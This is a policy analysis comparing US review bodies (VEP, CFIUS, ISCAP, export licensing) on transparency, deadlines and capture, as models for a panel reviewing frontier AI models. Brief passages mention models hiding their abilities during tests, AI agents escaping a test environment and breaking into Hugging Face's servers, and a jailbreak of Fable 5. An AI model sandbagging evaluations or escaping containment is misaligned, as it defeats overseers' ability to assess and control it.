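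A December 2019 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report on the VEP every year. The report gives the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review, the number they disclosed, and the number they exempted from review in each category. The committees can use these totals to check whether agencies are relying on the exemptions more often, but not to judge whether officials were right to keep a particular flaw secret.

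In 2018 GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an account of how it handles software flaws. Officials make the decisions largely within GCHQ, so fewer departments have a say than in the United States. But the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, oversees the process and reports every year to the Prime Minister, who puts a version of the report before Parliament. The commissioner does not hear appeals from software makers, but is outside the agency and can examine how officials handled actual cases, whereas the American law gives a congressional committee only numbers.

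### The public

Of the four bodies, ISCAP tells the public most about its decisions. The President's order requires it to inform the public of its rulings on appeals, and it posts these rulings online with the documents it has released. The Information Security Oversight Office has also published counts of the panel's cases and their results. A historian deciding whether to appeal can therefore see how the panel treated a similar document. The panel can be this open partly because it produces declassified text, which is by definition safe to publish.

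CFIUS is much more secretive about individual deals. The law exempts company filings from public records requests, and the Treasury generally will not confirm that a company has filed. Outsiders usually hear about a case because the companies announce it or the President blocks the deal. But the committee must publish an unclassified version of its annual report to Congress, with totals for reviews, investigations, withdrawals, mitigation measures and presidential decisions. A company can use these figures to judge how common mitigation measures are, but it cannot learn why a competitor had to accept them.

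The public learns less about export licensing, where the law protects the details of applications from release. BIS has published yearly totals of applications that it approved, denied or returned without a decision, but these totals don't show which department opposed an export or why. When the government adds a foreign company to the Entity List, it does publish the company's name and a short reason.

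The first public count of flaws disclosed under the VEP appeared in early 2025, more than seven years after the White House published the charter. According to the count, the government disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public in 2023. Agencies had already reviewed ten of them in an earlier year, so they had probably withheld those ten for a time. The 2019 law requires an unclassified appendix with the number of flaws disclosed and the number that makers are known to have repaired, but it leaves the number submitted for review in the classified part. The public therefore can't tell whether the agencies disclosed most of the flaws they reviewed or only a few. The count also omits how serious the flaws were and how long the government had known about them.

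### The framework for reviewing AI models

The government has told the public less about its AI framework than about any of the four bodies. It has published no text of the framework, whereas all four bodies have published their basic rules, though part of the VEP's rules remains classified.

高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that officials gave details of the framework only to the more than ten companies at the White House meeting on August 4. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely absent from this preview. Their absence is less surprising because the framework does not cover open models. But a new company planning its first closed model would also have to prepare for rules it has not seen, though its largest competitors have. Conner adds that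 outsiders cannot tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments that also test them, such as Britain's.

Congress has had trouble as well. Shortly before the August meeting, 高 reports, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria for evaluating models and its reasons for restricting Anthropic. Lawmakers also had to decide whether to extend legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. The administration had said its new vulnerability clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, would be hard to run without those protections, but it had not published the terms for companies taking part.

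The main attempt to get the documents is a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. On August 7, it filed requests with four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, and sued on September 1. Protect Democracy argues in its *Complaint* (2026) that each new model passes through the secret review within weeks, so documents released at the usual pace would arrive too late to be useful.

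The first release contained 132 pages from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of the text was redacted and that the pages revealed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussion. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement on the documents in September, but the administration then declined to produce the important ones. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, on behalf of itself and the other three agencies.

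The government did have to describe what it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list:

- The framework itself is seven pages long, has the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and bears the date July 31.
- The only record on legal authority is a draft of an executive order on AI security from May 24, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
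- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, that identify the partners cleared for early access to a model.

Those messages began the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 and continued for twelve weeks, well after the framework was complete. Clearing customers was therefore a regular government activity, not an emergency measure for one launch.

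The government withheld the framework partly under the FOIA exemption for national security, which covers only properly classified information. Yet Protect Democracy's complaint cites a news report from August 3 in which a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said that did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". Both positions could be right if a few passages describe the classified threshold, or if officials classified the document after the request arrived, which the rules permit when a senior official directs it. But the government also claimed that it could not separate out and release any part of the seven pages. That is difficult to believe of a document it had recently called unclassified and had discussed with more than ten companies.

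Another of its grounds was the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat information that companies give to the government. The act might cover an attack technique reported by a developer, but it is less clear why the act would cover the government's own rules for reviewing models. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds as of November 6. ISCAP could not help while the lawsuit was pending.

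### CAISI's unpublished evaluations

CAISI used to publish some of its tests of AI models. After the June executive order, administration officials told it to pause public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center, by then called CAISSI, was still not publishing its research in November.

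The pause makes the Fable dispute harder to judge. Anthropic described CAISI's view of its safeguards more favorably than a US official did to Axios, though the two may have been describing different stages of the talks or different versions of the safeguards. Outsiders have only these two accounts, and a short report from CAISI could have settled the point.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, has continued to publish. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, cites the institute's finding in May that AI models' ability to carry out cyber tasks on their own was doubling every 4.7 months. The institute also reported that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete every step of an intrusion by itself. Mythos was one of the models that worried American officials most, and these sensitive findings tell the public how capable it is without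 giving an attacker instructions, so the American pause was a choice rather than an unavoidable result of testing dangerous models.

### How much secrecy the government needs

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test questions. A developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them and avoid a review, and an attacker who saw them could learn which techniques officials consider most dangerous. Intelligence about particular attackers also has to stay secret. But neither reason justifies keeping developers from knowing what kind of model the rules cover.

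Michelle De Mooy's comparison with encryption is useful because the government has long separated which products its rules cover from how officials test them. Published export rules cover encryption products with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. Key length measures how hard the code is to break by trying every key, and an engineer can check it before designing a product, without knowing how officials will test the product. In October 2023 the government also published a performance threshold for advanced AI chips, although it considered those chips important to China's military.

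Companies can design around a published threshold. After the United States announced its first limits on AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia made two slightly weaker versions, the A800 and H800, that it could still sell in China. Officials thought these were too powerful and tightened the limits a year later. An AI developer could similarly aim for a model just below a cyber threshold. This would be harmless unless the model had learned to hide its abilities during the test. Keeping the test questions secret is a good protection against that, even if the threshold is public.

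But cyber ability is harder to describe than key length. A developer would learn very little from a minimum score on a secret test, so officials would have to describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to attack a well-defended network without human help. Developers could ask officials about the cases that remain doubtful, as Executive Order 14409 already allows. OpenAI uses published categories of this kind for its own models and put GPT-5.6 Sol in its "High" tier for cyber risk, as *Policy Pulse* notes.

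Protect Democracy asks for even less than this. Its lawsuit seeks only the rules of procedure, the terms, the participants and the criteria for access, not the classified tests or the threshold. Protect Democracy also points to the industry's response to an incident in July, when AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August 26, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organizations had published their own analysis based on about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. The comparison has limits, since OpenAI was describing an attack that was over, whereas in June officials were dealing with a jailbreak that might still have worked. That difference would justify hiding the jailbreak technique until Anthropic had fixed it, but not hiding the rules for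 deciding how to respond.

The government has a better argument for withholding the names of trusted partners. It says they come from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted for national security purposes. Publishing them could help a competitor and would tell attackers which organizations have a powerful model. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners, and the number of applicants they accept and refuse, without revealing anyone's customers.

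### A workable minimum

Most of what a fair panel would need to disclose has a precedent in at least one existing body or set of rules.

| Information | Audience | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of ability that lead to a review | Public | Export thresholds for encryption and chips |
| The procedure, members and criteria | Public | The VEP charter, with secret details in an annex |
| The legal basis and specific reasons for a restriction | Developer | BIS notices of intent to deny a license |
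| The unclassified evidence | Developer | CFIUS cases that may end in a presidential block |
| The deciding factors in each case, with a classified briefing on request | Congress | CFIUS notices after a case ends |
| The result of each appeal | Public | ISCAP's posted decisions |
| Yearly totals, including refusals | Public | The public version of the CFIUS annual report |

No existing body does all of this, and the practices may be harder to combine than to adopt one at a time. The model panel would also go beyond existing practice by giving written reasons to both sides and a summary to the public. ISCAP publishes results without full reasons, and when BIS gives reasons, it gives them only to the applicant. A public summary would therefore be partly an experiment, though the British institute's reports suggest that officials can describe a model's dangerous abilities in general terms.

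Publishing only totals would protect the anonymity of AI companies less than it protects that of companies before CFIUS. Nobody can identify one buyer among the 207 notices from 2025, but if the government restricted two AI models in a year, everyone in the industry would know whose they were. For the same reason, leaving the developer's name out of a case summary would achieve little. Announcing the restriction and its legal basis immediately, and delaying the technical details until the developer had fixed the problem, would be more useful.

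Some evidence would have to stay secret from both the developer and the public. Britain's commissioner suggests a partial remedy, in which a judge with access to the files checks how officials used such evidence and reports publicly on whether they followed the rules.

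## How long decisions take

The four bodies work at very different speeds. CFIUS clears most deals within 45 days, while ISCAP was still ruling in 2026 on an appeal from 2008. Their written time limits explain only part of the difference, because officials can often pause, restart or ignore the clock.

### Export licenses

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, officials must settle a license application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days of registering it. The 90 days are the sum of eight shorter limits.

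| Stage | Days allowed | Days since registration |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| The agencies make their recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The Operating Committee's chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| An agency appeals to ACEP | 5 | 58 |
| ACEP votes | 11 | 69 |
| An agency appeals to the Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| The Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| An agency's head appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

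A fully contested case can therefore take 81 days to get from the first referral to the President, who has no deadline. It can take much longer without breaking the rules, because the 81 days exclude time the applicant spends answering questions or negotiating conditions, and time officials spend checking the foreign recipient or consulting other governments. The rules give the Operating Committee's chair 14 days to decide, but the Bureau of Industry and Security says the chair decides "on average within 14 days", which suggests that some decisions come late.

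The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average for 2024 was 60 days. BIS compares these figures with the 90-day benchmark and adds that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work in 2025. But 90 days is the limit for a dispute that goes to the President, and very few applications reach even the Operating Committee. Applications on which the agencies agree should take about 39 days, so with an average of 62, paused clocks or missed deadlines are probably common.

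The average also doesn't reflect a pause in licensing early in 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* reports that in February BIS marked many new applications "Hold Without Action" while its acting head, James Rockas, reviewed them. A former official complained to senators that Rockas was personally deciding applications on which the agencies had already agreed. BIS resumed processing some applications late that month, but several lawyers believed it was still holding the sensitive ones, such as those for advanced technology going to China.

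*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation published in Transport Topics, found that the pause had lasted months and was still in effect in March. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the agency's statistics showed no change in how it issued licenses, and people familiar with the meeting said some staff groaned.

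Kessler's statistics could be accurate even if the pause happened, because an average over closed cases leaves out applications that are still pending. Suppose 100 companies apply on the same day, and BIS decides 90 of the applications in 40 days and puts the other ten on hold. After 300 days, the average for closed cases is still 40 days, although ten companies have been waiting for 300. If BIS then decides the last ten, the average rises to 66 days, but that increase may not appear until the next year's report.

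Other figures suggest the number of waiting companies grew in 2025. People familiar with the data told Bloomberg that BIS processed about 25% fewer licenses than the year before, while a person familiar with the bureau's operations said applications fell by only 15%. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days on average in the first half of the year. The average for all goods in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. This comparison is weaker evidence than a count of pending applications and their ages would be, because the association's members want faster licenses and chips may always have taken longer than other goods.

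### Foreign investment

CFIUS has 45 days to review a full notice of a deal. It can then investigate for another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances, and the President has 15 days to decide any case it refers. These limits add up to at most 120 days. Companies can also file a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days.

The committee usually meets these deadlines but seldom finishes early. In 2025 its median time was 30 days for declarations, 45 days for cases that closed in review, and 91 days for cases that closed after an investigation. The shorter declaration procedure works mainly for easy cases. The committee cleared 92 of the 140 declarations, but in 47 others it asked for a full notice or could not reach a conclusion, so those companies could face the longer process after waiting a month.

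Companies can restart the review period by withdrawing a notice and filing it again. They did this with 51 of the 207 notices from 2025, usually because the committee had found a security risk and the company needed more time to consider the committee's terms. *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, shows the share rising from 18% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. The company formally requests each withdrawal and the committee must approve it, but a company that expects a refusal on day 90 has little choice but to ask.

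Refiling also makes the published times look shorter. The committee counts each notice separately, so a deal that spends 90 days under one notice and 60 under the next does not appear as a single 150-day case. Kirkland & Ellis (2026), another law firm, finds that almost a quarter of notices since 2022 have run past 90 days and ended in a refiling.

Government shutdowns cause delays that are even harder to see, because the committee's published averages exclude them. Three shutdowns stopped its clock for more than 120 days in late 2025 and early 2026. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) warns that the figures measure time on the legal clock, not how long a case actually takes. The longest shutdown, from February 14 to April 30, 2026, affected only parts of Homeland Security but stopped the clock for the whole committee. An AI panel with seven member departments could have the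 same problem if its deadlines depended on every department having a budget.

### Software flaws and classified records

The VEP charter sets short deadlines for the early stages. The NSA's secretariat has one business day to circulate a flaw, and agencies with a stake in it have five more to agree or object. If they disagree, they have seven business days to seek a consensus. The Equities Review Board meets monthly, or sooner for urgent cases, but has no deadline for its decisions. When it chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the software's maker within seven business days.

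If the board keeps a flaw secret, it has to reconsider the decision later. The charter allows a year for this, although Mozilla noted that the White House official Rob Joyce spoke of a six-month window. There is little evidence of how long reviews take. Ten flaws disclosed in 2023 had been reviewed in an earlier year, which suggests that at least some makers waited a long time to be warned.

ISCAP is far slower. A requester can go straight to the panel only after an agency has left a request unanswered for a year, or an appeal for 180 days. In a notice of August 17, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) gave the panel's staff 30 days to ask the agency for its file and the agency 60 days to respond, but set no deadline for the panel's ruling.

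More than 1,200 appeals were waiting that month, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Over half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. The panel can now vote to send such a case back, which gives the agency another year for a first decision or another 180 days for an appeal. ISOO presents this as a reform and says its staff will track the returned cases. Returning cases may clear the panel's docket, but it could also give an agency that ignored a request for a year a second year to decide.

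*Unlocking History* (2024), an article on the legal research site LLRX, reports that appeals routinely take more than a decade and counts 244 pending appeals from 2015 or earlier. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* page records that on August 31, 2026, the panel released 38 documents in an appeal from 2008. The panel also ruled on appeals from 2022 and 2023 about the September 11 attacks in time for the 25th anniversary, so it can move faster when it prioritizes a case.

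### The June dispute under each timetable

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The table shows each procedure's deadline for deciding a complete case received that day, assuming it took all the time allowed, without pauses. None of the four existing bodies could have heard Anthropic's objection, so the table compares only their timetables.

| Procedure | First decision | Final decision |
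|---|---|---|
| Export committees | August 4, by the Operating Committee's chair | No deadline for the President, who could receive the case as late as September 10 |
| CFIUS | July 27, at the end of the review | October 10, by the President, after an extended investigation |
| VEP | July, at the board's monthly meeting | No deadline |
| ISCAP | June 12, 2027, by the agency | No deadline |
| Rasser's proposed agency | June 15 | About July 15 |
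| Model panel | June 29 | July 13, if it first ordered a delay |
| Actual events | June 26, partial access to Mythos 5 | June 30, with Fable 5 back on July 1 |

The export date is for a case in which the departments disagreed. If they had all supported a license, BIS could have approved it by about July 21, or sooner if they answered quickly. ISCAP's timetable looks slightly better if the case starts as an appeal to the panel itself, but the agency would still have had until September 10 to send its file.

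Anthropic's talks with the government ended before any of the existing bodies would have had to decide. That is a good argument for informal negotiation, at least for a company with enough staff and influence to keep senior officials negotiating. But the officials had no deadline, and the controls ended only when those officials were satisfied, so Anthropic could not have told its customers on June 12 whether the outage would last a week or six months.

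Rasser's 72-hour deadline would have run from Friday evening to Monday evening. A narrow finding by then might have restored Fable 5 more than two weeks earlier than the negotiations did. But if three days had not been enough for the testers to check the claim, they could have issued a temporary order that kept the model offline until mid-July, longer than the actual restriction.

### The cost of waiting

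New models came out so often in late 2026 that a delay of a few weeks could use up much of a model's time at the frontier. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that the model, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks. An export license decision, at the average of 62 days, would have taken longer than those seven weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, five months after Fable 5. The June outage took up about an eighth of that time, and a 90-day review would have taken up more than half.

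A model keeps some of its value to customers after its successor arrives, and a developer can keep working on the next one while it waits. Waiting harms a developer most when it is the only company that has to wait, because its customers may move to a competitor and some will stay there after the restriction ends.

Frequent releases also reduce the benefit of a long restriction. If a rival releases a model with the same cyber abilities a month later, keeping the first one offline no longer protects anyone from those abilities. A short delay can still help by giving software makers time to fix flaws before more attackers can find them. Officials who want a months-long restriction would have to show that competing models are unlikely to catch up, or restrict those models too.

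Short deadlines are more realistic for AI models than for exports because there would be far fewer cases. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day. If six developers each submitted a model every two months, a panel would receive 36 a year, and with 30-day reviews, about three would be open at any time. But each review would require far more testing than a routine license does. With its small staff, CAISI might struggle to test three frontier models at once, especially if an emergency interrupted the work.

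### What happens when time runs out

A time limit protects a developer only if there is a consequence when officials miss it. The 90-day limit on export licenses was in force throughout the 2025 pause, and companies still had to wait. Under the export rules, a missed limit does not result in a license, and *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) expressly gave companies no right to enforce its timetable.

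The same rules show how much the default outcome matters when an agency doesn't respond. An agency that misses its 30-day limit loses its chance to object, which helps the exporter. But when BIS tells a company that it intends to deny a license and the company replies with new evidence, the denial still becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS says that it has changed its mind.

While the other bodies deliberate, their defaults mostly favor restriction or secrecy. A disputed record stays classified until a final decision, according to the National Archives' *Classification Challenges* page. A software maker remains unaware of a flaw while agencies discuss it. A foreign buyer can sometimes complete a purchase without clearance, but most would hesitate because the President could later force them to sell.

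What happens when an AI panel misses its deadline matters more than how long the deadline is. If a panel has 14 days to rule but the restriction continues when it misses the deadline, officials who want the model offline can keep it there by doing nothing. With a 45-day limit after which the restriction ends, the developer at least knows the latest date on which it can return to the market, and the department has a reason to prepare its evidence promptly.

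The model panel uses the second kind of default, with shorter time limits. Its weakness is that a developer could also benefit from delay, by withholding test results until the deadline passed and then putting a dangerous model back on sale. The panel could address this by pausing the time limit when the developer fails to supply specific evidence that the panel has requested in writing. Requests from the department that imposed the restriction should not pause it, because officials could then extend a case by asking one question after another.

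Nominally voluntary extensions can also weaken a deadline, as they have at CFIUS. On day 13, an official could tell a developer that the panel will probably rule against it the next day, but might decide more favorably if the company agreed to wait. Most companies would agree. A limit of one extension of up to 14 days would allow useful negotiation without letting delays continue indefinitely.

The model panel would also need rules for what happens after the deadline:

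- The department should not be able to impose the same restriction again without new evidence.
- The President should have a deadline for deciding a petition, and the panel's ruling should take effect if the President misses it. Without this rule, a developer could win in two weeks and then wait months for the President.
- The panel should keep working during a government shutdown. Stopping the clock would have extended some restrictions by 76 days in early 2026, while letting it run with nobody at work could release a model that no one had examined.

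Releasing a model by default when the panel misses its deadline still carries a serious risk, because a deadlocked vote or a staff mistake could make a dangerous tool available to millions of people. Keeping the model restricted by default would avoid that danger, but it would also give the department the outcome it wants without requiring proof. It would be better to make missed deadlines rare, with enough staff and substitutes for absent members, and to let the department go to court if it has strong evidence and the panel cannot act.

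### Emergencies and scheduled reviews

A scheduled review can begin when the developer submits a complete file. BIS and CFIUS both start counting the days once they have checked that nothing important is missing. CFIUS accepted formal notices in an average of 3.44 business days in 2025, so this check need not cause much delay. The model is not yet on sale, no customer depends on it, and the developer can plan for 30 days of testing.

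In an emergency, someone has to act before anyone can do a thorough review, because if the threat is real, every hour of access may help an attacker. The deadline for the hearing then has to run from when the restriction takes effect. Customers lose a service they are using, and officials already have the evidence that led them to act. If the deadline ran only from when officials completed their file, they could postpone the hearing indefinitely.

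The panel also has a narrower question to start with in an emergency hearing, where it can first decide whether the reported danger is credible enough to keep the model offline while testers examine it. In a scheduled review, it has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, which may require tests of many abilities. In June, testers could have run the Amazon prompts on Fable 5 and on rival models over the weekend. They would have needed longer to find out whether a variation of the technique could defeat the safeguards more widely.

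Rasser's plan allows for both steps. Under the model panel's rules, the department only has to file its evidence within 72 hours, so a weak filing could keep a model offline until the panel ruled, up to 14 days later. The panel should also hold a provisional vote within those 72 hours and lift the restriction unless a majority finds a credible and serious risk. It could then use the remaining days to test the evidence properly and assess the effect of any milder restriction.

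## Who influences the outcome

A public body is captured when an interest it should judge impartially steadily controls its decisions. Three interests could capture a panel on frontier models: the AI companies it reviews, a rival company that supplies evidence against a competitor, and the White House. Developers as a group tend to want lenient rules, but a rival may gain from a strict ruling against one model, and a President may favor or oppose a particular company.

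A phone call before a favorable decision proves little, because companies with good arguments lobby too. Comparing cases gives better evidence.

| Source of influence | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The industry | Officials treat similar applications differently depending on a company's payments or personal contacts |
| A rival | Officials restrict a model on a competitor's word before anyone else has tested the claim, and ignore the same weakness in other models |
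| The White House | Decisions change with the President, or with the President's stated wishes, while the evidence stays the same |

### Chip sales to China

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China without a license. It reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip.

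Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on Congress's two tax committees, describe the H200 arrangement in a letter on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2026). The chips came from factories in Taiwan and had to pass through the United States for a security review. The government collected a 25% tariff when they arrived, and Commerce then licensed their export to China. Wyden and Neal call this an unconstitutional tax on exports. The arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales. On chips worth $1 billion, it would collect $250 million if Commerce approved the sale and nothing if Commerce refused.

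That money goes to the government, not to the officials who grant licenses. The letter also makes more personal allegations, based partly on press reports. It says that Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, directed at least $26 million toward Trump's personal priorities, such as the White House ballroom, before Trump allowed the H200 sales. It also says that Commerce approved Chinese buyers with military ties, including some with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If that is correct, officials failed to make basic checks, which could be due to either carelessness or favoritism.

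Diplomacy may also explain the policy. A second letter from Democrats, on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), cites a July 2025 Financial Times report in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the easing of chip controls to a trade deal with China. A President may ease the controls in exchange for something else, and Nvidia would benefit whether or not it had influenced the decision.

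In November 2026, a scandal at Nvidia raised a question about the officials who enforce export controls. News reports said US intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, of working for Chinese intelligence. She had been close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

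According to a New York Times account retold in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The investigators declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow procedure strictly. Some officials worried that the lawyer's contact with investigators broke the rules and might compromise the investigation. Commerce later suspended its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and Justice took over.

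In November, Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate information. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) summarizes the statement as saying that inspectors visited Megaspeed in June 2025, Nvidia put the company on a no-sale list the same month, and Justice took the lead after the inspection. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different reasons for the transfer, and neither shows that Kessler did what Nvidia wanted. Public Trust Tracker's timeline, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), separates allegations from established facts and lists no charges and no payment to an official.

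The government was also slow to blacklist Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick over the delay in November, and Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List since October 2025, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*. Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Commerce has since blacklisted the company. *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Lutnick is due to answer senators' questions on December 17.

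An interagency committee can add names to the Entity List by majority vote. Yet Bessent said publicly that "Commerce has the pen". If he was right, votes matter less than control over which cases the committee considers and when the government publishes the result. A panel on AI models would need a rule letting any member put a case on the agenda.

*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang has admitted some Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is evidence that the controls failed, but not that Nvidia caused the failure. BIS has lost 19% of its staff since 2024, which could also slow an investigation. Congress, the FBI and Nvidia's board are all investigating, and so far there is no official finding that the company bought or steered a licensing decision.

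There is better evidence that licensing depends on access to senior officials. In the Bloomberg article that Transport Topics published, people familiar with BIS said that Kessler tells companies that complain about delays to call him to get a license approved. They also said that he insists on being able to veto nearly every license, and that Lutnick often demands the final word. A person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false. The regulations give the head of BIS a role in appeals but no defined role in ordinary applications. A small exporter may be less likely than a large company's lawyers to know how to reach Kessler, or even that a call would help.

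### U.S. Steel and the change of President

The Nippon Steel case allows an unusually clear comparison because two Presidents ruled in opposite ways on the same purchase, that of U.S. Steel. When CFIUS failed to agree in December 2024, the decision went to President Biden, who had said in March that U.S. Steel should remain American-owned. He blocked the sale on January 3, 2025. The steelworkers' union and Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival steelmaker that had tried to buy U.S. Steel, had both opposed it. Trump had also opposed the sale during his election campaign, but as President he ordered the committee to review it again in April 2025 and allowed it in June.

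Both decisions involved the same buyer from Japan, a close ally, but the conditions were different. The companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a "golden share", which lets the President veto decisions such as moving production abroad or the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. The promise about production addresses Biden's stated concern about the domestic steel supply, but the location of the headquarters matters much more to Pennsylvania politics than to national security.

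The case suggests political control but doesn't prove that either President ignored the evidence. It also isn't typical of CFIUS, which settles nearly all its cases without the President. But a decision to take a leading AI model off the market would attract at least as much attention as the sale of a steel company, and a President would probably care about most of an AI panel's important cases.

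White House control does not always help companies. On November 15, 2026, BIS announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, with an exception for some buyers with American headquarters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the remote access limits the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

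If Commerce had been too close to Nvidia, this intervention may have corrected the problem. It also shows that the White House and another department can write a bureau's rules when they are unhappy with its work. Writing general rules is a normal task for an elected President's staff, but judging disputes is different because the White House was sometimes a party to the AI disputes of 2026. For example, its offices asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and officials who answered to those offices could not have judged that request impartially.

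### Amazon's report about Fable 5

The June shutdown is the main evidence that a rival company could influence decisions about AI models. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed his researchers' jailbreak findings to Bessent before Lutnick sent his letter. Amazon develops its own AI models, so it could win customers from a restriction on Anthropic.

But Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so the shutdown could hurt Amazon too. Jassy may have thought the jailbreak was dangerous, and according to Herrera and Nolan, White House officials encouraged him to go to Bessent. A company that finds a serious flaw in a competitor's product should be able to report it, and a procedure that discouraged such reports would make the public less safe.

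The published facts partly fit the pattern in the table. Nobody outside the government knows whether an independent tester confirmed the findings before Lutnick acted. Commerce did not restrict the competing models that, according to Anthropic's tests, could find the same flaws, though officials had a reason to treat Fable differently because of its link to Mythos. A single incident also does not amount to capture, which requires steady control.

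A panel could reduce the risk by setting conditions for accepting a company's report. The company would disclose its financial interests in the product and its competitors, and supply the exact prompts it used. Testers with no ties to either company would run those prompts on the accused model, the reporting company's models and a few others. Officials could still act immediately in an emergency, but they would soon learn whether the danger was limited to one product.

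### The testing center's reporting line

A panel whose members voted freely could still reach the wrong result if someone else controlled its evidence. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would be an important source of that evidence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The center also has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' version of the story.

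The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center about six months earlier.

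Their offices' concerns led to the limited preview of GPT-5.6. If a similar dispute came before a panel, the people supplying the test results could be reporting to the people who had asked for the restriction. CAISSI already lacked independence from the Secretary of Commerce, and the new arrangement would bring it closer to another party in these disputes.

The change may have an innocent reason. Several agencies test or use frontier models, and a White House office can coordinate them more easily than a small center inside the Commerce Department can. No published evidence shows that anyone has altered a result. An outsider would need to compare the testers' original conclusions with what officials later told a developer or the public to check this, but CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

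### Would a permanent body be easier to capture?

Rasser expects critics to say that industry or politicians would capture a new AI agency, and replies that the present system is already worse. In June a competitor reported privately to a cabinet secretary, and officials decided the matter behind closed doors, without independent validation or a public written record. Rasser argues that a statutory agency must carry less risk than a system that depends on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number".

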